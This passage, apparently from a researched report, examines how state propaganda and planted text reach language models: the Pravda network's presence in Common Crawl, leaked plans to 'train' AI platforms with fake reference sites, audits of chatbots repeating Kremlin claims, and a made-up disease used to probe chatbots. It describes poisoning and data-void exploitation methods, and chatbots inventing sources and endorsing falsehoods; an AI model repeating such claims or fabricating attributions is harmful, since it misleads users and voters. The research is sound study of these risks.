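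The strongest evidence for a different cause comes from *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which compared seven small open models before and after post-training. The researchers gave each model descriptions of conflicts between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and had it choose which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no significant preference, even though it was trained mostly on Chinese text. After post-training, it favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, while the three Western models shifted away from China.

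These results make it unlikely that a model's overall attitude to China simply follows from its pretraining text. They are weaker evidence against pretraining text as the explanation for the gap between languages. All seven base models leaned somewhat further towards China when the question was in Chinese, as one would expect if the Chinese text they were trained on was more favourable, though in most of them the shift was small. In the three Western models the shift was larger after post-training, perhaps because that training changed their English answers more than their Chinese ones. Across all seven models, however, the increase was too uneven to rule out chance. The test also concerns disputes between countries, and Bladon and Bent accept that a forced choice may miss preferences that a base model would show in other ways.

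*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models and found that the language of the question explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in political neutrality as the choice of model did. Neutrality also varied across languages in similar ways from model to model. This suggests that the companies share some common influence, and web text is an obvious candidate because they draw on much the same supply of it but carry out post-training separately. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, likewise attributes Western models' poorer results in Chinese to Chinese training text, but it infers this from the models' answers and does not test it.

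Governments' speech restrictions can also affect models even without state news in the training data. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten models to write political criticism. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34% of such requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, and that some cited local law as their reason. The likely cause is caution learned in post-training, combined with accurate knowledge of the law.

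State-coordinated media probably accounts for part of the difference between commercial models' Chinese and English answers. The size of that part is unknown, because ordinary Chinese text and post-training also shift answers in the same direction in at least some models.

### Influence without a plan

Data poisoning and LLM grooming are deliberate, but Waight and colleagues found no evidence of a plan to influence models. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that the results do not show that governments control their media with chatbots in mind, or that AI companies set out to please those governments. China's leaders controlled the press to influence their own citizens long before chatbots existed, and the effect on models appears to be a by-product of that control.

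Training works the same way whether or not a text was meant to influence a model. Text written for Chinese newspaper readers has apparently influenced models by accident, but a government that deliberately wrote for models could choose its languages and topics for that purpose. Waight and colleagues expect governments to try this if they aren't already, and investigators suspect that the Russian operators of the Pravda network are doing so.

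## The Pravda network and its path into web crawls

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish posts from Russian news agencies, official Russian websites and pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging service Telegram. The sites target readers in dozens of countries, often using machine translation. "Pravda" is Russian for "truth", and the network has no connection with the Russian media outlets of the same name.

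### Who runs the network and how much it publishes

*PORTAL KOMBAT* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online, gave the first detailed account of the network and identified 193 connected sites. The oldest, from 2013, were local news portals for places in Russia and Ukraine, and much of their content was harmless news about sport and festivals. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers in Ukraine. Most articles on these sites stirred up resentment of the Ukrainian authorities or followed the fighting. In June 2023 the operators opened five more sites for western countries, with "pravda" in their addresses, which published 152,464 articles in less than three months. The operators seem not to have checked the translations. For example, one French article called the foreign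 minister, Catherine Colonna, "the Column".

In a second report the same month, VIGINUM traced the sites to TigerWeb, a small web company in Russian-occupied Crimea whose founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had run news portals since at least 2013. VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb was working for someone else but could not identify the client. The Kyiv Independent reported that the European Union imposed sanctions on Shevchenko and the company in July 2025 for spreading pro-Russian propaganda in western countries.

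In the latest count, *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), the Finnish company CheckFirst found 15,046,455 articles on 88 sites in 47 languages, published between June 2023 and late October 2026. The sites were still publishing about 18,000 new articles a day in the final month.

The American Sunlight Project estimated that the Pravda network was publishing 3.6 million articles a year in early 2025. It counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours, then scaled the result up to 97 sites and a full year. The estimate was rough, because a single Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample. Axios and others then misreported it as the number of articles published in 2024, a claim that has often been repeated. CheckFirst's yearly totals, which exclude likely duplicates, imply only about 3 million articles for the whole period from June 2023 to the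 end of 2024. The estimate was too low for 2025, as the American Sunlight Project had warned, since CheckFirst counted 6.8 million articles that year.

### Are the readers machines?

The American Sunlight Project argued in February 2025 that the network is aimed mostly at programs, such as web crawlers. The sites were hard for people to use, with no search function, overlapping pictures, and home pages that often stopped loading as a reader scrolled down. The site for the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer, and its surviving accounts on X followed one another and had few other followers. Russian propagandists have spent heavily elsewhere to win large human audiences, so the group inferred that a network making so little effort to appeal to people has another purpose.

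Low traffic is weak evidence of that purpose, because a cheap operation that tried and failed to attract people would also have low traffic. Machine copying and translation cost very little, and a contractor may be paid for volume. The American Sunlight Project itself describes two other possible motives, both involving human readers. The operators may want to saturate the web so that more people see their claims, or to have people see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a statement more believable. They have had some success in getting other sites to link to them. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia.

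The timing is also ambiguous. The American Sunlight Project points out that the network began in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. But Shevchenko was registering news portals in bulk long before that, including 25 on one day in December 2013. Many later sites appeared shortly before elections, according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). New addresses covered almost every EU country before the European elections of June 2024, and one for the United States appeared the day before the presidential election that November. This schedule makes more sense for influencing voters than models, which might not learn from the text until months later.

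VIGINUM's explanation of the network's purpose does not mention AI, but the agency found that the operators had optimised the sites for search engines. The French site could reach the top of Google results for narrow queries about current events, though it did not appear among the first results for general searches such as "France Ukraine". This optimisation would help the network reach Google users, and it would work equally well on a chatbot that searches the web.

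Axios reports that John Mark Dougan, a former American law enforcement officer who lives in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is often cited as evidence of intent. It shows that the idea was circulating among Russian propagandists, but he wasn't speaking for TigerWeb. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* connects him with Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation.

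### The leaked plans for "Project 2026"

The most explicit evidence that Russian operators want to influence AI comes from another organisation, the Social Design Agency in Moscow. The United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned it for supporting Kremlin disinformation. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, written for Bloomberg News, Baker and Bengani (2026) examine 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. They describe an effort called Project 2026 to build reference sites resembling Wikipedia, along with news outlets and fake think tanks.

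A planning document about Germany, dated 15 January, records that the agency had created 200,000 web pages. Each month, the agency aimed to edit 100 articles for search engines and use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia, written two months before the country's election in June 2026, describes a copy of Wikipedia in which editors would insert Russia-friendly passages into the most-read pages. The agency planned to host the site in Turkey to hide its origin and hoped for 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

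The files are probably genuine. Most carry no agency logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that they resemble documents from an earlier leak. Bloomberg also used old internet records to confirm that all 42 websites visible in the agency's screenshots existed, almost all at the same Russian internet address. The Armenian outlet that first reported on some of the files believes they came from a hack, according to armenia.co.il's *Kremlin hybrid campaigns against Armenia and European countries*.

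Plans and targets do not show that the project worked, and an agency that depends on government funding has reason to exaggerate. Baker and Bengani found three sites with pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia, but the hosting company suspended them in June 2026. A lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that such copies could last without many editors updating them. But even a site with no readers could end up in a crawl. The agency's use of "train" is also unclear. A monthly target would suit retrieval better than pretraining, because new pages can appear in search results within days.

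Bloomberg's account doesn't connect these plans with Pravda. VIGINUM found one small link. From October 2023, 304 automated X accounts belonging to Doppelganger, a Russian campaign known for imitating western news sites, shared six Pravda articles. US authorities attribute Doppelganger to the Social Design Agency. The leak makes it more plausible that other Russian operators have the same aim, but the evidence that Pravda shares it remains circumstantial. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, says the network is "almost certainly" intended to shape models' answers, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

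### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Crawlers collect the pages whether or not the operators intend it. In its 2026 audit of Common Crawl, DFRLab found 37 English-language Pravda articles in the entire archive as of November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 articles had arrived in one month, they would have been about one in 50,000 of that crawl's pages.

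DFRLab attributes the growth partly to how the operators set up their sites. The Pravda site has a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which pages they may visit, and a sitemap, a list of links that makes it easy to copy the whole site quickly. Many ordinary publishers provide both for search engines, so this is not in itself a sign of LLM grooming. A change of address may also explain part of the steep rise. The operators moved the English site from pravda-en.com to news-pravda.com during 2024. If DFRLab counted only pages at the newer address, the figure of 37 leaves out anything that Common Crawl had saved from the old one.

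Common Crawl has copied only a small part of the network's output. CheckFirst counts 2.4 million articles on the English-language site by October 2026, so the 40,000 pages DFRLab found were probably a few per cent of what the site had published at the time. If Pravda pages survived filtering at the same rate as the average document in the Olmo 3 pipeline, about 1,500 of the 40,000 would remain after the removal of spam and duplicates. English news articles probably survive at a higher rate than average, because the pipeline also discards everything in other languages, but the network publishes the same article at many addresses, so more of its pages would be removed as duplicates.

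DFRLab nevertheless expects the pages to skew models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. But the network mainly covers the war in Ukraine, which has been reported so heavily that there is plenty of other text on most questions about it. The risk seems greater for minor incidents and local politics that few other outlets cover. DFRLab did not test how the pages affect answers on either kind of subject.

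It also expects a stronger effect in languages other than English, although it gives a page count only for English. The network has sites in Welsh, Basque and Galician, where a few thousand pages would be a much larger share of the available text. The high shares of state media that Li and colleagues found in some smaller languages make this plausible. But the American Sunlight Project found nothing on the Basque site specifically about Basque communities, so a model might learn little from it about the topics that most distinguish Basque text.

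Because the network only copies material from other sources, its pages may also add less to a model's training than the same number of original pages would. A Pravda article taken from the state news agency TASS repeats claims that a crawler can also find on TASS's own site, so blocking only one of the two sites would still leave those claims available on the other.

### What a Llama model could complete

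DFRLab ran a completion test like that of Waight and colleagues to find out whether crawled propaganda reaches a finished model. It gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. A model that reproduces a long, distinctive passage has almost certainly seen it in training. This kind of test works best on a base model, and DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B Base, one of the few very large base models that anyone can download.

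Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab therefore could not measure how much Pravda text the model had memorised, and tested older propaganda instead. One article, from the Russian state broadcaster RT, repeated a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Other material came from Doppelganger and from Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names.

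| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama 3.1? |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda articles | About 40,000 by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| RT article on biological laboratories | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelganger's site "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge sites | Pages without the article text | No |
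| Chinese state broadcaster's press release | Full text | Almost word for word |

The RT result is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in Llama's training data. It does not show that the model accepts the claim, because a model can memorise an article and still reject its content when a user asks about it. It also does not show how common such memorisation is, since DFRLab gives no success rate for a larger sample of RT articles and no comparison with ordinary news.

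DFRLab concludes from the Doppelganger result that text in Common Crawl does not always reach a model, perhaps because Meta filters its data before training. That is possible, but models cannot recite most of their training text, and they memorise repeated passages far more readily than passages that appear only once. The 17 copies of the RT article may have mattered more than the 10,000 pages from Doppelganger's site, if most of those pages were different from one another. We cannot tell from the model's failure to reproduce them whether Meta removed the text or the model learned from it without memorising the wording.

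Common Crawl's archive lacks the text of the Glassbridge articles because a browser has to run a JavaScript program to fetch it. Common Crawl saves each page as it first arrives, without running such programs, so it stored nearly empty pages. A crawler that runs them would get the text. Press releases on the same sites were part of the original page, so Common Crawl saved them in full. Llama reproduced one in which a Chinese state broadcaster advertised its documentary about the Iraq war. The broadcaster had also issued that release through PR Newswire, so the model may well have learned it from another site.

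The audit therefore doesn't show how much Pravda text any model was trained on. Developers of newer models may have used the pages or removed them, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes at least one team that blocked the network's addresses. For the few models whose developers publish their training text, anyone can check more directly by searching that text for Pravda articles that remain after filtering.

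### Whether only retraining can repair a model

A company can immediately block a bad website from a chatbot's search results, but DFRLab argues that "the only fix" for propaganda in a model's weights is to retrain the whole model at great expense. DFRLab did not test this claim. It cites an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise large models, but those documents created a backdoor, which is a different problem from learning false claims about the world.

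The claim is doubtful. Post-training already suppresses some of the falsehoods that a base model has learned. Waight and colleagues moved a Llama model towards a government's account with 6,400 scripted articles, so further training on reliable text can presumably move a model back. Companies also replace their models often, which makes the damage less permanent than DFRLab suggests.

Such repairs may be incomplete. A model trained to give the correct answer in English might still give the false one in Serbian, or when a user words the question in an unusual way. Developers can also correct only the falsehoods they know about. Full retraining has the same limit, because a new model will learn the same propaganda unless the developer first finds it and removes it from the data.

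## How often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda

To find out how much Russian propaganda reaches chatbot users, researchers ask chatbots about false Russian claims and count the answers that repeat them. Their results range from 5% to about 70%. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked very different questions and counted different things.

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In March 2025 it tested ten leading chatbots on claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of cases, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real response in 18.22%, according to Gizmodo's *Russia is grooming global AI models to cite propaganda sources*.

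That April, Maxim Alyukov and three other researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, five of which they adapted from NewsGuard's report. They asked each question several times from Britain and Switzerland. Their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which appeared in a Harvard journal in October 2025, reports that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

The British think tank Demos focused on one Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and tested five models on them in English, French and German (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). *AI Manipulation*, by the lead researcher, Miller (2026), reports that 16.6% of the 3,000 answers served the operation's aims.

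The highest figure comes from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses news sites. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives rates of 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 71% for Mistral Large, based on 128 answers from each. GDI deliberately chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026, is by far the largest audit. An automated system put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. When the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the Kremlin's account. The rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

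NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a newer test that also involved NewsGuard. In July 2026, six chatbots debunked false claims from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time.

| Audit | Source of the questions | Size | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Chosen claims from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeating a false claim | 33.55% |
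| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | NewsGuard's claims, widely debunked claims and obscure claims | 13 questions, 4 chatbots | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Miller | Articles from one Russian operation | 50 claims, 5 models | Endorsing a claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR | Recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | 30 questions, 6 chatbots | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
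| GDI | Topics chosen as data voids | 2 models | Repeating a claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine | 6,000 questions, 5 models | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### The mix of questions

An invented example shows how all these figures can be right. Suppose that a chatbot repeats falsehoods in 70% of its answers to data-void questions and in 2% of its answers to other questions. If data-void questions make up a share *v* of the test, its overall rate is

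70% × *v* + 2% × (1 − *v*).

| Data-void questions in the test | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| All | 70% |
| A tenth | 8.8% |
| A hundredth | 2.7% |

The same chatbot could therefore match GDI's result or score lower than the chatbots in Alyukov's test. It would match NewsGuard's 33% if just under half of the questions fell in data voids.

Real chatbots can differ this much from one topic to another. The Armenian news outlet CivilNet tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude on seven false or manipulative stories aimed at Armenia before its election in June 2026. One story came from fake videos that seemed to show the rock musicians Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. Months after CivilNet exposed the videos, its researchers asked the chatbots in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised him. *How AI models have become a new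 tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that the chatbots confidently answered yes in 11 of 24 cases.

Only one of the chatbots' 144 answers to neutral questions about the other six stories was wrong. Their error rate was 46% on the story about the artists and below 1% on the rest. If CivilNet had left out the story about the artists, the chatbots would have seemed almost never to answer neutral questions wrongly.

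The fake videos may not have caused all 11 answers. Claude's main example of a critic was the singer Serj Tankian, and Gemini named a musician and an actress, but CivilNet found no such criticism from any of them. The chatbots may have found the false story online and added details, or guessed that a prominent politician would have famous critics.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many real questions fall in data voids. Google told NPR that the questions in NPR's test were "rare" and not representative of normal use. Greene and Shapiro's questions about ordinary news are probably closer to what people ask, but a program wrote them from news reports, so they are not a sample of users' questions. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. Even if data-void questions are rare overall, many voters in a small country might ask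 about the same rumour just before an election.

A few unusual questions can also make a small test's rate misleading. Alyukov's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same response when asked again. If all four chatbots had failed every time on one more of those questions, the overall rate would have risen from 5% to almost 13%. The larger audit in the preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) is much less exposed to this problem. The preprint criticises earlier audits for using few questions, choosing them by unclear methods and neglecting the randomness in models' answers. But a larger test still gives an average over its mix of questions, and a low average can include some topics on which chatbots often fail.

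### Mistaken users and willing propagandists

The wording of a request can matter as much as its topic. CivilNet asked chatbots about each false story in three ways. Propaganda appeared in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions, 4.2% of answers to questions that assumed the story was true, and 53.3% of answers to requests to write in support of it.

CivilNet suggests that the chatbots did better on leading questions than on neutral ones because they recognise an openly false premise more easily. But the difference is only about five answers, and the story about the artists accounts for almost all the errors on neutral questions. The much higher rate for the third kind of request is less surprising, since the chatbots were following instructions.

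Across all three kinds of request, the rate was about 21%. Excluding the instructions to write propaganda, it was about 6%, close to Alyukov's result. A false answer to an honest question misleads the person who asked it. Someone who orders a propaganda article already knows what it will argue, but the article can still mislead people who read it later.

NewsGuard has often included both kinds of request in its audits, so its overall rates cover more than just users who want to know the truth. The test with NPR used neutral and leading questions but no requests to write propaganda, which may partly explain why its failure rate was lower than in March 2025. The claims and chatbots tested had also changed.

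*Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of its answers when asked about them as a typical user might. Each time it did, it cited Russian state-affiliated media. In seven earlier NewsGuard audits, it had cited such media in only 4% of answers to similar questions. This suggests that a chatbot's use of sources can get worse over time, although a change in the claims tested could also raise the figure.

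### Repeating, citing and warning

Auditors also disagree about whether to count answers that repeat a false claim but warn the user about it. Axios' *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda* reports that in NewsGuard's June 2024 audit, 152 of 570 answers contained explicit disinformation and another 29 repeated a false claim with a disclaimer. NewsGuard counted both groups, for a rate of 31.75%. The rate would have been 26.7% without the answers that had disclaimers.

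Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for combining the two kinds of answer in its 2025 report and for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers. But if disclaimers were about as common in 2025 as in 2024, they explain only a small part of the gap between 33% and 5%. The study's use of questions that did not come from NewsGuard does not explain all of it either. The five questions adapted from NewsGuard produced 160 of the study's answers, so even if all 21 answers that supported falsehoods were among them, the rate would be only 13%. The rest of the gap could come from which NewsGuard questions the researchers chose, differences between the chatbots, or NewsGuard's requests for propaganda.

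GDI's 70% also includes answers with warnings. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48%. As a share of all answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. The two models repeated claims at almost the same rate, but Claude was more likely to tell the user that a claim was doubtful or wrong.

One of GDI's questions was about Russia's claim to have captured Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation. GDI would count this as repeating the claim with a warning, while Alyukov's team would presumably not count it as support for a falsehood. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. A single answer from each model would not have shown reliably how either responds.

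A chatbot's warning that a story may be false does little good if readers miss it. When NPR asked Meta's chatbot about a false story that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, the chatbot attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR classed such mixed answers as "muddled" and counted them as failures.

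Demos was stricter about sources. Besides the 16.6% of answers that served the operation's aims, it counted another 30.9% that discussed the topic without telling the user that the foundation was under sanctions or untrustworthy. The two groups total 47.5%, but leaving out information about a source is not the same as repeating a falsehood.

Other researchers count citations instead. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of their answers about the invasion of Ukraine. The test used 300 questions in five languages, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. But a chatbot may cite such a source to rebut it, or to report accurately what the Russian government says. In Alyukov's audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, but only four used the links to support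 a false claim. Many of the others warned that the claim was unverified, but about a third of them presented the propaganda as one side of "conflicting reports". Such answers can also mislead readers, although they are not counted in the 5%.

Which chatbot looks best depends on the measure. In Greene and Shapiro's audit, Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them. None of these measures fully captures slant. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) found consistent leanings in how models described the war, for example in their emotional language and choice of place names, which standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect.

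### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR entered the same 30 questions into four search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. For this comparison, it counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot's answer only if it did not challenge the claim at all.

The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked the false claims most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on very few cases. The comparison between chatbots and search also assumes that a user who searches will notice the one reliable link among several false ones, so the advantage of chatbots may be larger in practice.

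However, web access has not made chatbots uniformly more accurate. NewsGuard regularly tests them on false claims in the news, many of them unrelated to Russia. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Between those tests, companies connected more chatbots to the web and made them less likely to decline questions, as Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains. A chatbot that declines a question neither repeats a falsehood nor corrects it. The rate was a little over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That test used only ten claims, so a change of a few points between rounds may be due more to which claims were chosen than to any change in the chatbots.

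### Data voids or grooming?

NewsGuard presented its March 2025 result as evidence of LLM grooming. Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids better explain why chatbots link to Pravda. They reason that if grooming had worked, chatbots would cite the network in answers to many kinds of question. In their audit, 14 of the 34 answers with Pravda links were to NewsGuard's very specific questions, and the other 20 were to questions that closely matched Pravda stories about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

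This pattern fits the data-void explanation but does not rule out grooming. The same number of false statements has a far greater effect where there is little other text, as the earlier arithmetic on obscure questions showed. Successful grooming, whether through training or search results, should therefore also show up mainly on obscure topics.

Both explanations can be true of the same answer, because a propagandist can deliberately exploit a data void. NewsGuard's own staff have made this point. Crovitz blamed data voids as early as 2024, in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and Sadeghi, who co-wrote the March 2025 report, describes them in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) as gaps that propaganda exploits.

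The main disagreement is over whether the Pravda network's operators target these gaps deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues doubt it, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not western media have covered the subject. They argue that operators trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on neglected topics. That is a good argument against careful targeting, but a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many gaps even if nobody chooses them, and its operators may know this.

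Demos claims to have stronger evidence that the Foundation to Battle Injustice intended to influence chatbots. Miller reports that 98% of the foundation's audited pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, and he takes this as a sign that the operators designed the pages for machines. But a standard plugin for WordPress, a popular publishing system, adds this setting automatically, according to flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a blog post critical of the study. Demos's website has the same setting, so it is weak evidence of a plan to influence chatbots.

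Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Publishers can unintentionally create these shortages of reliable sources, known as data voids. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that leading newspapers in democracies often charge for access or block AI crawlers. A chatbot may therefore lack reliable sources on a subject that journalists have covered well.

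### Separating search results from training

Most of these audits measure retrieval more than what models learned in training. The false stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers collected the answers in mid-July. A model whose training ended before a story appeared could not have learned the story that way. The Russian claim about Volnoye dated from 19 July, and Mistral repeated it in an answer about the situation in August.

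NewsGuard's test could not show that the ten models had learned Pravda's claims, though news coverage has sometimes obscured this. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed NewsGuard's result to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about "the retrieved data" of chatbots.

Checking answers for links does not fully settle whether a claim came from a web search or from training data. GDI noticed that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so an answer without links may still come from a search. An answer with links may also draw on training data. Miller attributes Demos's results to retrieval, and the 437 different links in the answers show that the models found the foundation's material online. But the foundation has existed since 2021, long enough for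 its claims to enter training data. As flyingpenguin objects, Demos did not check what the models would have answered without searching the web.

A better design would ask the same model the same questions with web search off and then on. Freuden and colleagues tested GPT-4o with and without web search, but the tests also covered different subjects, so they cannot isolate the effect of searching. The false claims would need to be older than the model's training data. Some existing questions would suit this purpose. Estonian researchers, for example, have written questions about long-running Russian narratives such as the justifications for annexing the Baltic states, according to AI-Radar's *The Challenge of Disinformation and Large Language Models*.

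The test would also need a comparison group of equally plausible false claims that nobody had published. Suppose a model with search off accepts 12% of the propaganda claims and 10% of the unpublished ones. Most of its errors would then be guesses, and only the difference of about 2 percentage points would suggest it had learned the propaganda. If it accepts 30% of the propaganda claims with search on, retrieval would account for roughly another 18 points. Researchers could check this by blocking the propaganda sites from the search results, as GDI did in a small trial with Claude.

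Even a careful comparison of this kind could miss falsehoods that post-training has suppressed. Training data can also contain corrections, and Wack told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once it is trained on them. To measure the propaganda's own effect, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes it. Waight and colleagues came close to this with their Llama experiment on Chinese scripted news.

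*Friend or Foe?* (2026), the nearest equivalent for Russian claims, audited models that anyone can download and run without a search engine, comparing ones adapted for Ukrainian or Russian. On questions in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, while the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly. The audit attributes the differences mainly to the training text, the languages it covered and the format of the questions. Readers therefore cannot judge a model's resistance to propaganda from the country or language its developers had in mind.

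## An invented disease and poisoned medical data

When a chatbot repeats a Russian claim, outsiders can rarely tell which page it came from, because many sites carry the same story. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made tracing much easier in 2024 by inventing a disease called bixonimania. Nobody had used the word before, so a chatbot that brought it up unprompted must have got it, directly or indirectly, from text her team published.

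### Two blog posts and two preprints

The team published only two blog posts and two papers about the disease, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 *Nature* feature by Chris Stokel-Walker. The posts appeared on Medium in March 2024. The papers followed on Preprints.org, a site for studies that other experts have not yet reviewed. The disease supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after long exposure to blue light, such as light from screens.

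Both papers contain jokes that any attentive reader should notice. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) was posted on 26 April under the names of Izgubljenovic and three other fictitious researchers. It reports a program that detects the disease with 92% accuracy, and calls this impressive "as this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgements thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise. *Bixonimania* (2024), posted on 6 May, describes a randomised trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and finds the strongest effect in skin types Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI. Both papers define blue light as wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which actually run from green to red.

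Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she expected the experiment to fail. She thought the word "bixonimania" appeared in too few places for chatbots to pick it up, and that some filter would catch the preprints. But in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called the invented disease "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease.

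Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids. Answers to questions that named it are weaker evidence that a chatbot had used the planted text, because a model can call an unfamiliar condition "intriguing" and "rare" simply by accepting the question's premise. A chatbot that supplies the name itself has used the planted text. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and named bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

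She had designed the experiment to show students where models get their information, not to measure how often the models repeat a falsehood. Measuring that would require asking questions many times and comparing the answers with those about a second invented disease that nobody had written about.

Nobody knows how many patients received such an answer either. About a third of American adults used AI for health information or advice as of March 2026, but only the companies can see the conversations, as *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper describes a man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after asking ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation and never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. Someone who bought blue-light glasses instead of having an eye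 infection treated would be even harder to trace.

### Why so little text was enough

In the earlier example of an obscure question, 17 false statements outweighed three true ones. When a disease is invented, the first false page is the only text about it, because health agencies don't publish pages denying diseases that nobody has heard of. This makes bixonimania an extreme case of the data voids that also affect chatbots on political topics.

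The planted text had much less influence on answers to questions about symptoms, because doctors have written a great deal about red and itchy eyelids. That would explain why conjunctivitis came first and bixonimania last.

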